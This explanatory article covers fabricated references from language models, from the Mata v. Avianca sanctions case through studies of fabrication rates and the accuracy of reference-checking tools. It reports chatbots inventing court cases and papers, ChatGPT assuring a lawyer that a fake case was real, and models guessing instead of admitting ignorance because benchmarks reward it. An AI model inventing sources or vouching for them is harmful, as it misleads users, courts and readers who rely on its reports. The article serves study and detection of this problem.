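# Fabricated references as evidence of undisclosed AI authorship

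## What fabricated references are and how language models produce them

A fabricated reference cites a book, paper, court case or other source that does not exist. Language models are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next, and they readily produce such references when asked for sources. Since 2023, judges, editors and readers have found fabricated references in court filings, scientific papers, news articles and official reports, often where the writers had not mentioned using a language model.

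The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit in a New York federal court in which Roberto Mata said a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, believing it was a "super search engine".

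In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed what happened next from the chat history and sworn testimony. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it returned a general discussion without any cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me more cases" and similar prompts, and it returned descriptions of decisions, at least six of which no court had issued. On 1 March 2023 Peter LoDuca, a colleague with the right to appear in that court, signed and filed the brief. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases in it. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca handed in excerpts that had also come from ChatGPT. Schwartz admitted where they came from on 25 May, after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions.

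On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, made them write to the judges whom the fake opinions named as authors, and dismissed Mata's suit. By then the affair had reached the front page of the *New York Times*, according to *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023), on the legal news site Above the Law. The lawyers' persistence weighed heavily against them. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

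### What counts as a false reference

Castel looked closely at one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which the brief attributed to a federal appeals court in 2019. The clerk of that court confirmed that the court had issued no such ruling. The volume number in the reference leads to an unrelated case from a different court, and the docket number leads to another case. *Varghese* is a fabricated reference in the strict sense, because the cited work does not exist.

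A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets its details wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, quotes a corrupted reference to "MuSR", a paper on testing the reasoning of language models. The reference leaves out two authors, adds a researcher who did not write the paper, and names the wrong conference and year. A search for the title still finds the paper.

A misrepresented source is real, and the reference to it may be perfect, but it does not support the claim the author cites it for. The text of "Varghese" that the lawyers handed in relied on *In re Rimstat* for a point about bankruptcy, but the genuine decision at that citation concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct. A catalogue search exposes a fabricated reference at once, and a corrupted one if the checker compares every detail, but the checker has to read a misrepresented source to find the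 mismatch.

Some references could be called either corrupted or fabricated. "Varghese" also cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as an appeals court ruling of 2008. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name, but in 1996 and on a different question. Researchers who measure fabrication classify such cases by different rules, which changes the rates they report.

When people find a false reference, they tend to conclude all at once that a model invented it, that a model wrote the text around it, that the author hid the use, and that nobody checked. *Mata* supports only some of these conclusions. The chat history proves that ChatGPT invented the cases, but Castel found that Schwartz had written the brief himself, quoting from the excerpts. Schwartz did hide the use until 25 May, and even then he said that ChatGPT had served to "supplement" his research when it had been nearly all of it.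 LoDuca read the brief for flow and grammar and opened none of the cases. Schwartz did look for *Varghese*, but he failed to find it and kept silent. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the chatbot answered that it was.

Using a language model, having it write the text, and concealing its use are separate things. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude to help edit *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* and disclosed this in a note at the end. Someone else may write every sentence unaided and ask a chatbot only for the two references still missing.

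### How a model composes a reference from memory

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far. The program picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the string and repeats the process. Training sets these probabilities to match patterns in the training text. A model without a search tool has no catalogue to consult, only a compressed record of which words tend to follow which.

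If someone asks a language model for a 2023 paper on recognising objects with event cameras, a type of image sensor, the most likely continuation is text laid out as a reference, starting with names. Surnames common in computer vision get high probabilities, as do co-authors who often appear beside them. Next come a title, probably containing the field's stock terms, a conference that publishes such work, a year matching the request and a page range in the usual form. Ansari found a reference like this in a published paper. It listed four authors, the title "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", a real 2023 conference and pages 1 to 5, but the conference published no such paper. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as combining real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues that statistically belong together.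 The model generates each part to fit the parts before it, without comparing the result with a list of existing works at any step.

A request for references prompts language models to fabricate them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put questions on the same topics to ten models, with and without asking for references. Without that request, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Similarly, the model in Schwartz's chat cited no cases until he asked for them.

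Language models get references to well-known works right more often because those references appear many times in the training text, in nearly the same words. After the opening words of a famous title, the correct continuation is more likely than any other. A reference to an obscure paper may appear in the training text only once or not at all, so many continuations are about equally likely.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this a mathematical form. The paper comes mostly from researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They asked how well a model could tell true statements from false ones if someone used it as a judge. The test set is half true statements and half plausible errors drawn at random, and the model "accepts" a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They proved that

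err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of the test set that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which ordinary training tends to make small. When wrong answers far outnumber right ones, the middle term almost vanishes, and err is then at least about twice err_iiv. Misjudgement is unavoidable for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

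Volume numbers, page ranges and digital object identifiers (DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles) are arbitrary in the same way. Titles are somewhat less arbitrary, but chatbots can get them wrong too. The researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own doctoral thesis, and none gave the right title or year.

The bound applies only to a model fresh from its first stage of training, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Later training could therefore teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to, because the standard tests that developers optimise for give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Consistent with this, 24 of the 26 recent models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined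 to supply a reference in fewer than 3% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1%, which shows that models can decline much more often.

Several experiments confirm that models cite well-known work more accurately. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, which has a very large literature, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. In the computer science references that Xu and colleagues collected, the fabricated share rose from 27.61% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. The newest works are the least likely to have appeared in a model's training data. All ten of Naser's models did worse when he asked for "recent and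 influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones.

When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three identical runs, Naser could match it to a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared in only one run. The model learns the fixed details of a real reference in training, but it makes up different details for an invented one on each run.

A fabricated reference looks correct because real references follow rigid templates that appear millions of times in the training text, which makes the layout the easiest part to learn. The parts are often real too. Schwartz told the court that the case captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts had all sounded authentic, and the judges named in "Varghese" do exist, though one sits on a different court. Among the fabricated references from GPT-4o, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to a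 real article on an unrelated subject. A reader who clicks the link and sees a journal page may look no further.

### What search tools change

Many chatbots and research products now look things up before they answer, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds documents that resemble the question, and the language model writes its answer with those documents in its input. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to an open-book exam. The model can copy the year of a court decision from the retrieved record instead of reconstructing it from what they call its "hazy internal knowledge".

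Models rarely invent references when they can choose from records they are given. In an experiment in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a set of records in the prompt, and at most 1.2% of any model's references matched no record. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figure was 0.09%. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the same model fabricated 21.3% of the references it agreed to supply from memory. The tasks differ, but a gap that large is hard to explain by anything except the records.

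In real searches, fabrication varies with the tool and the length of the list requested. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) covers 641 references from mid-2025 chatbots. Of these, 3% were fabricated and 64% had wrong details. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches and verifies at length, fabricated none, and 78% of its references had no errors. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology questions, no tool invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh place. Nine concerned a single emerging topic, so the model seems to have filled the list from patterns once it ran out of articles it could find.

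With invented references mostly gone, most of the remaining errors are corrupted references and misrepresented sources. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as free or nearly free of such errors. Between 17% and 33% of the time, the tools' answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, so these figures are not rates of invented cases. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules, and the LexisNexis tool applied an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned. The tests date from 2024, and the tools may well have improved since.

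Magesh and colleagues trace such errors to both the search and the model. The search may fetch a document that is worded like the question but comes from the wrong jurisdiction or period. The model may then misread the document, or give more weight to what it learned in training than to the document itself.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found clear signs of this reliance on memory in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete entries in BibTeX, a file format for references. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The models got 92.7% of fields right for much-cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. If they had copied what their searches found, how well known a paper was should have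 mattered far less. More searching did not help much either. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini only 8, but Gemini was more accurate.

The remedy that worked best was to fetch the official record with an ordinary program and have the model revise its entry against it. Rao and Callison-Burch raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% this way. Some evidence is less favourable to search in general. Xu and colleagues turned on web search together with step-by-step reasoning for their 13 models and found no consistent effect on fabrication. However, they reached the models through an intermediary service, and a search option does little if the model still writes from memory.

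### How often models fabricate references

Measured rates of fabrication vary with both the model and the test. In an early study, *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and its successor, GPT-4, 18%, which suggested that the problem might fade as models improved. But a 2024 study put GPT-4's rate at 47% for computer science titles, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

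Later tests have covered more and newer models. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three chatbots in March 2026 with their search functions turned off, asking for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and telling them not to fabricate any. In the broadest recent test, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without web search.

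| Study | Models | Share of references fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 (2023) | 55%; 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o (June 2025) | 19.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released from December 2024 to September 2025 | 14.23% to 94.93% |
| Naser | 10 models (published March 2026) | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3; GPT-5.3; Grok-4 (March 2026) | 8%; 27%; 50% |
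| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models (April and July 2026) | 10.2% to 98.4% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if they could trace it to an actual publication, however many details were wrong. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to the nearest database record and counted everything below 80 as false. When he had a sample of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 checked, 71 were genuine works. Counting that band as real lowers his range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, which is probably closer to the true rate of invention. Results for the same model can also differ widely between tests. DeepSeek's V3.1 fabricated 14.23% of references in Xu's benchmark and 28.9% in Naser's.

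Newer models generally fabricate fewer references. Topaz and colleagues found that 55.4% of responses were fabricated across all 26 models they tested, compared with 35.3% across the five released in 2026. Small models did worst, with Mistral's Ministral 3B at 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, largely because it declined so often. Among models that seldom declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 13.0%. Newer models in the same family do not always improve. Naser found that the rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

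A language model can find the right paper and still get the reference wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model in the test by Topaz and colleagues, got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%. Over the whole test, when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it almost always got the journal and year right, but its list of authors was correct only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had a genuine first author followed by invented names.

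### The form of machine-made references

Ansari classified 100 false references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading artificial intelligence conference. In 66 of them, the authors, title, venue and identifiers were all invented. Another 27 mixed true and false elements, as the "MuSR" entry does. Four attached the valid identifier of one paper to the description of another, two still contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one was notable mainly for its convincing but invented title.

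Ansari also recorded a second fault for each reference, which was a plausible but non-existent title in 63 cases and an identifier that led somewhere else in 29. He reports that all 100 references were faulty in more than one way, but this figure is less striking because his method assigned every reference a second category, and he did the sorting alone. The observation is still useful, since the authors, title, venue and number are often wrong together, and checking only one of them may not reveal a problem.

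Naser's results seem to show the opposite. Only 6.0% of the false references in his experiment were outright inventions, and he concluded that models mainly distort real works. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two counted. Naser classed a reference as an invention only if it scored below 30 points, and a year that matched the nearest record earned 20 points by itself. A reference with an invented title made of a field's usual words would easily pass that mark and count as a distortion. Ansari worked from references that an automated search had failed to verify, which excludes many of the milder errors. His proportions describe what such a search catches, and a model's raw output contains more distorted versions of real works.

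One of the 100 references Ansari examined, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared with the same errors in an early version of another group's preprint. That group later corrected the reference. Ansari infers that a model had learned the mistake from the preprint, though an author could also have copied it by hand.

Unlike a fabricated reference, one with an ordinary human slip, such as "Smtih" for "Smith" or the wrong year, is otherwise intact, so the work is easy to trace. Xu and colleagues found a harder case in a 2021 conference paper, which predates ChatGPT. It cited Kenny and Keane for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a title that no database contained. The real title spells out the abbreviations and has a long subtitle, but the citation gave the right authors and conference, and a patient search turned up the paper.

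Errors of that size in a title are rare in human work. Xu and colleagues compared the titles in published papers' references with the closest database records and found that 0.4% were at most 90% similar, against 50.3% of model-generated titles. Even without using a model, people sometimes cite works that do not exist, but a human error usually affects one part of a reference and leaves enough of the rest intact to find the source.

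## How references are checked, singly and across millions of papers

A reference check is essentially a search for the cited work. People check single references by hand and use software for whole archives. Either way, a failed search may mean the work does not exist, or only that the search missed it.

### Checking one reference by hand

A recent survey paper on language models cites a 2022 article in the journal *Patterns*. The reference gives the title "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" and names Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen as authors. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found this reference while checking the bibliographies of 50 such surveys. It includes a correctly formed DOI with the right prefix for *Patterns*.

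A checker starts with the identifier, because it should lead to exactly one work. If it leads to a page with the same title and authors, the check is over. No other result settles whether the reference is real. In İlter's audit, 30 real works were cited with an identifier that belonged to a different work, and five with a DOI that led nowhere. The ACM, a computing society, also displays some numbers as DOIs that nobody ever registered. A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real either. Two fabricated references in the same audit had the correct number of a real paper on arXiv, a large repository of preprints, but an altered title and author list.

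Next the checker searches for the exact title in Google Scholar and in the field's catalogues. No publication matches the *Patterns* reference's title and authors. A failed search alone does not prove that a reference is fabricated, because authors rename papers between preprint and publication, people shorten titles when they cite them, and no index is complete. Even when the title matches, other details may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with the correct title and conference but the wrong names for all four authors.

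The author's own list of publications often explains a failed title search. Schramowski published an article on this subject in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, with Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others. Its title begins "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases". The reference in the survey has the right lead author, subject and year, but the wrong title, journal and DOI, and wrong first names for two co-authors. İlter counts it as fabricated. A more lenient checker could call it corrupted, since a reader can work out which article it corresponds to.

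Sometimes the supposed author is the first to notice a fabricated reference. Naddaf and Quill's *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* gives the example of the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who did not recognise a reference when Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited him. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Fabrications cannot be caught this way when the names are invented or very common, such as "Alex Brown and James Wilson", whom Xu and colleagues found cited in one paper.

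The last step is to open the journal at the volume and pages given. This can show whether a paper exists when a search cannot, because a search index may miss papers that appear in the journal's complete table of contents. Xu and colleagues checked a reference to a 2018 article on detecting tampered hardware with thermal maps, in volume 54 of *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*. Google Scholar had an entry for it, but the volume and page did not match the journal's records for that year, and the journal's archive contained no such article. They also went through the complete proceedings of a 2021 computing conference to check a supposed paper. The reference with four wrong authors also failed this test, because no paper in those proceedings starts on page 974.

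The contents page shows that the journal did not publish the work there, but the work may still exist elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suspect that some untraceable references point to internal or restricted papers. Even when the work is found, it may not support the sentence that cites it, as the librarian Aaron Tay points out.

Checking references by hand is slow. Sixteen research assistants working for Xu and colleagues needed about a month to review the 2,530 suspect references left after a program had screened 2.2 million.

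### The automated procedure

Programs that check references differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract the reference list from the paper, either from the author's source files or from the PDF.
2. Separate each reference into fields such as authors, title, journal, year and identifier.
3. Search one or more indexes for the title, and look up the identifier if there is one.
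4. Score how similar the cited title is to the titles that the search returned.
5. Accept the reference if the best score reaches a set threshold.
6. Send the rest to a wider search, and what still remains to a person.

The score in step 4 usually starts from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

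similarity = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the distance and |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two titles in characters. Sakai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both set the threshold at 0.9, and İlter set it at 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, two titles of 60 characters can differ by up to six edits. That allows a typing error or a lost hyphen, but also a different short word, which can turn a real title into an invented one. İlter therefore also required every substantive word of five letters or more to have a close counterpart in the other title.

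İlter's procedure also distinguishes references it searched for but did not find from those it could not check, for instance because a database did not respond. Without this distinction, a program would report every failed connection as a possible fabrication.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, applied the procedure to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four archives. Three hold mostly preprints: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the study used a random tenth of them.

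*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the matching rules. Zhao and colleagues first set aside the 18.2% of references that had no title. They searched for each remaining title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two open catalogues of research, and retrieved the 20 most similar records. A record counted as a match if the titles were at most three edits apart, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of the titles' combined length. This first pass matched 95.1% of references.

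Many of the unmatched references pointed to news articles, reports and other non-academic material, or had badly extracted titles. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out the non-academic ones, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model then extracted the titles again from the references' raw text, and a second search cut the share to 1.54%.

The remaining references were looked up in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, or if at least three other works had cited it. The threshold was three because a citation in the paper being checked may be enough for Google Scholar to list an invented work.

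#### Counting only the excess

Even after all this, an unmatched reference is not necessarily fabricated. References went unmatched before ChatGPT existed, at a rate that stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not label any single reference as fabricated. They treat the earlier rate as the baseline rate, which reflects ordinary errors and gaps in the indexes, and count only the excess above it. They estimate the excess with a regression:

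U = α + ε_t + γ_j + η

For each reference, U is 1 if it is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. The term γ_j accounts for works in some journals always being harder to find than works in others, α is a constant and η is random error. The term ε_t measures how much more likely a reference in month t is to be unmatched than one in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Multiplying ε_t by the number of references in month t gives the estimated number of fabricated ones.

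The same reasoning gives the probability that an unmatched reference is fabricated:

p_t = ε_t / (ε_t + u₀)

where u₀ is the baseline rate. If the baseline were 0.3% and the excess 0.6%, two in three unmatched references would be fabricated, but the calculation would not show which two. To test the approach, eight students searched the web by hand for 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025. The share they judged non-existent was broadly in line with p_t.

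The method assumes that ordinary matching failures have continued at their old rate. But catalogues take time to list new works, so papers from 2025, which cite the newest literature, may have more unmatched references for that reason alone. The Google Scholar search and the hand check reduce this risk. The method also misses some fabricated references, which lowers the estimate. It checks only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors. It also accepts any fabricated work that three other papers have already cited.

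#### What the audit found

In August 2025 the estimated shares were as follows.

| Archive | Papers examined | Estimated share of references fabricated | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number is evidently scaled up to the whole archive, since the sample is too small to contain so many. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, with the last months projected from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier ones.

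The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after researchers had started using it for writing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that gather citations automatically. In the experiments, however, search tools made fabrication rarer. These tools could still have increased the number of fabricated references if they led researchers to use far more machine-supplied ones, but the audit cannot separate the effect of a lower error rate from that of greater use.

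The fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers. Over the period, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN had the largest increase in heavily affected papers, at 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers there rose by 7.4. The most likely explanation is that authors accept a few of a model's suggestions without checking them and find the rest of their references in other ways.

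Two findings connect the rise in fabricated references to language models. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated rate of fabrication rises with the estimated use of AI in writing (r = 0.441), and individual papers whose abstracts look more machine-written also have more fabricated references. The supplement describes two measures of AI use, the scores that the style detector Pangram gave to 127,182 abstracts and a statistical estimate from the vocabulary of all the abstracts. The correlation across subfields is moderate, with differences in AI use accounting for about a fifth of the variation in fabrication rates. Both measures are based on abstracts, not on the reference lists where the fabrications appear.

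Papers with fabricated references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last-named authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN the gap was 73.2%. By 2025 the gap in yearly output had largely closed. Names in fabricated references are 22.2% less likely than names in real references to belong to any known researcher, but those that match a known researcher belong to people with 68.8% more publications than their counterparts in real references. One would expect this if models build references from the names that appear most often in their training text.

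Existing controls remove only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such submissions were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Among PubMed Central journals, rates were highest in those with the lowest impact and lowest in those with the highest impact, with no steady trend in between.

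### How accurate the checking tools are

An archive-wide estimate can correct for false alarms, but an editor who checks a single manuscript has to decide about each reference. The detection company GPTZero sells a checker that it says catches over 99% of false references. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on references from real manuscripts. It caught 338 of 467 false ones (72.4%) and wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 correct ones (47%). The researchers have a rival tool, which did much better in the same test. They also count a reference as false if any important field is wrong, which may explain some of the missed references but not the wrongly flagged ones.

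Shi and colleagues also built a test set from clean official records, on which GPTZero wrongly flagged only 17% of real references. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the clean set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 from actual manuscripts. A tool tested only on clean references can therefore look far more reliable than it will be in use.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free checkers, none of them their own, on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which were faulty. The best checker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The most cautious flagged 20 good references and missed 15 faulty ones. The sample comes from only three documents, and HalRef, which did worst on good references, works with the layout of one family of conferences. Still, none of the five was close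 to reliable enough for an editor to act on its results without further checking.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, ran a larger test with 2,526 entries, most of the false ones made by altering real records. They asked twelve language models to judge entries from memory, and also tried a program that only looked up DOIs. The DOI program wrongly flagged the lowest share of real references, 4.3%, but caught only 21.8% of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged the highest share, 70.2%.

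With up to five database lookups per entry, GPT-5.1 caught more of the false references (96.7%) but also flagged more of the real ones (47.8%), because it tended to reject an entry as soon as one database had no record of it. A better rule is to flag a reference only when several databases have no record of it. Kim and colleagues got their best results by running their own rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a model. They call these results an upper bound, since they developed the program alongside the test.

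| Checker | Tested by | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' own tool | Shi and colleagues | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97.0% | 50.7% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 93.9% | 47.9% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 87.9% | 39.4% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 72.7% | 74.6% |
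| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | Kim and colleagues | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The false positive rate matters more than it may appear to, because fabricated references are rare. If b is the share of references that are fabricated, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

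share of flags that are correct = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Suppose 2% of references are fabricated, the figure Kim and colleagues use for a typical conference. Among 1,000 references, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag 18 of the 20 fabricated ones and 158 of the 980 real ones, so about one flag in ten would be correct. At the 0.39% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, about one flag in 46 would be correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that a flag should prompt a person to check the reference and should not count as a finding.

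Several flagged references in one paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single one. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers from language-technology conferences and then checked them by hand. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5.45% contained a fabricated one. The share was 40.7% with three flags, 60.7% with four and 100% with nine or more. Extraction errors seldom occur together in one bibliography by chance, whereas an author who pastes in one invented reference has often pasted in others. However, about two thirds of the confirmed papers had only one or two flags, so a rule requiring three or more would miss them.

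### Where checks go wrong

The clearest example of a faulty check is İlter's own. In January 2026 the first version of the paper stated that 17% of the references in the 50 surveys could not be traced to any work. A reader asked how this fitted with the paper's other figures, and İlter rechecked the data. The program had taken the references from PDFs, where spaces had disappeared, so a DOI ran into the web address after it. Because the combined string did not lead to any work, the program reported the identifier as invented. It had also read fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

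İlter then repeated the audit from the authors' source files. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 references listed as untraceable in the first version, and nine were in papers from which the program had extracted nothing. İlter made the final judgements with help from the language model Claude but no second human checker, so the exact count could shift, though only by a tiny amount compared with the fall from 17%.

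Extraction from PDFs causes problems in other audits too. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a widely used extraction program, sometimes recovered only about ten of a paper's 50 references because it lost the ones that ran on to later pages. An audit in *The Lancet* avoided badly extracted titles by starting from identifiers, but according to Badalova and Mayr it could verify only about 97.1 million of its 125.6 million references this way.

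Other false alarms come from real works that the indexes do not cover, such as theses, workshop papers and articles in small journals. Zhao and colleagues noticed unmatched references to non-English journals in PubMed Central, where authors cite an article by either its original title or a translation. To reduce these errors, they dropped journals that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. Web pages, software and blog posts cause similar problems. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' program flagged, 490 pointed to non-academic sources, 1,301 were real works that people found after a longer search, and 739 were invalid.

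Recent papers are also hard for language models that check references from memory. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged as fabricated 41.1% of the real papers in Kim and colleagues' main test, which were mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed almost no such increase, but this may be because their training data included the later papers.

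Checks also accept false references. In İlter's audit, the first automated pass flagged only five of the 13 fabricated references as likely fabrications. The program treated the other eight as partial matches because their titles were close to real ones. One cited the well-known paper "Self-Refine" by its correct arXiv number but gave invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Zhao and colleagues' rules would probably accept it, since they allow one title to begin with the other. Comparing authors would catch some of these fabrications, but only when the title search finds the real work. In the audit, the automated author comparison exposed only two of the nine fabrications built from parts of real publications.

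### False entries in scholarly indexes

Google Scholar is a sensible last place for a checker to search because it covers more than the open catalogues, but it also lists works that do not exist. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". The entry usually has a citation count but no abstract or link to a text. Such entries are useful for real works that exist only in print, but entries for invented works look much the same.

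Tay examined one such entry, which had collected 43 citations. It was for an education paper that its supposed authors never wrote. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Tay thinks human error may explain at least some of these, but the journals were so poor that even their dates are doubtful. When Tay asked a free version of ChatGPT with web search to find the education paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had cited the paper.

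Human and software errors can spread in the same way. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited "AugMix", a real paper, under a wrong title. Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that version. They traced the mistake to the conference website OpenReview, whose citation button gave that title.

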